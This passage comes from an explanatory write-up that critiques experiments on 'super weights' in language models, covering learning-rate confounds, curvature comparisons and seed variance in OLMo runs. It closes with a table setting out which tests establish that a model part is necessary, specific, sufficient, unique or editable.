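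The random control may not match the selected weights. The search by magnitude covered all the main matrices, and only 52 of the 100 largest weights were in down-projections. If the researchers trained weights from this list, many were in attention or gate matrices, while all the random weights were in down-projections.

Every training experiment used a learning rate of 0.0001, and the paper reports no tests of other values. This matters because the same change to a weight affects the output much more when the weight's input is large. The selected weights had an average magnitude of 0.206 and changed by about 8%, or 0.017. If the input to such a weight is 0.1, the output changes by only 0.0017, but if the input is 500, it changes by 8.5. In one of the runs that included neighbours, the training loss rose from 2.00 to 201.92, which often means that the learning rate is too high.

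A smaller learning rate might therefore have prevented the collapse. But halving Llama 7B's super weight barely affected the model's accuracy, so an 8% change to one super weight isn't necessarily harmful. The damage may come from changing many large weights at once.

Subramanian and colleagues also propose that the loss curves much more sharply at super weights, so a step of a given size does more harm there. They tested this in a different model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, by comparing suspected super weights with random weights. They predicted that the suspected super weights would have about 100 times the curvature, but in more than half of the comparisons they had less (the median ratio was 0.86). The average ratio was 2.48 and the largest was 74.5, so the explanation might hold for a few weights but not for the typical one.

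The random control used only one seed, so its gain of 3.5 percentage points over the untrained model could be unreliable. Results for LoRA on the attention matrices varied widely. In OLMo-1B, it scored 66.88% in one experiment but averaged 62.90% over ten seeds in another. In OLMo-7B, it scored 77.3% in one run but averaged 66.05% over ten, which is below the untrained model's 73.3%. Still, the 38-point gap between the random and selected weights is far too large for this kind of variation to explain.

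The experiment is good evidence that training only a large group of high-magnitude weights can wreck a model at this learning rate. To test whether super weights are good targets for training, a researcher would have to train only the two weights traced in OLMo-1B, try several learning rates, and compare the results with those from training other pairs of large weights in the same matrix.

### Which test each claim needs

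A part of a model can be necessary, sufficient or unique without being all three. Llama 7B needs its super weight, but restoring the massive activation without the weight recovered only some of the lost accuracy, so the activation isn't sufficient by itself. In Alpaca-7B, changing any one of several attention heads was enough to make the answers more truthful, so none of those heads was unique. Even if a part is unique in a trained model, the task may not require it, since models trained without massive activations can predict text equally well.

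| Claim | What it means | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary | The model fails without the part if everything else stays the same. | Remove the part, try more than one replacement value and compare the damage with that from removing similar parts. |
| Specific | The part matters for one function and not for the model's performance in general. | Look for a double dissociation, using tasks that each isolate one function. |
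| Sufficient | The part's activation is enough to produce the behaviour. | Put the activation into a damaged run or a run on a different input, and check whether the behaviour appears in full. |
| Unique | No other part could do the same job. | Remove the part and retrain others to replace it. Also try to produce the behaviour with optimised changes in other places, including random ones. |
| Editable | Changing the part is a good way to change the behaviour. | Make the same edit there and elsewhere, tuning the settings for each location. Test paraphrases and unrelated tasks, and check whether further training brings the old behaviour back. |
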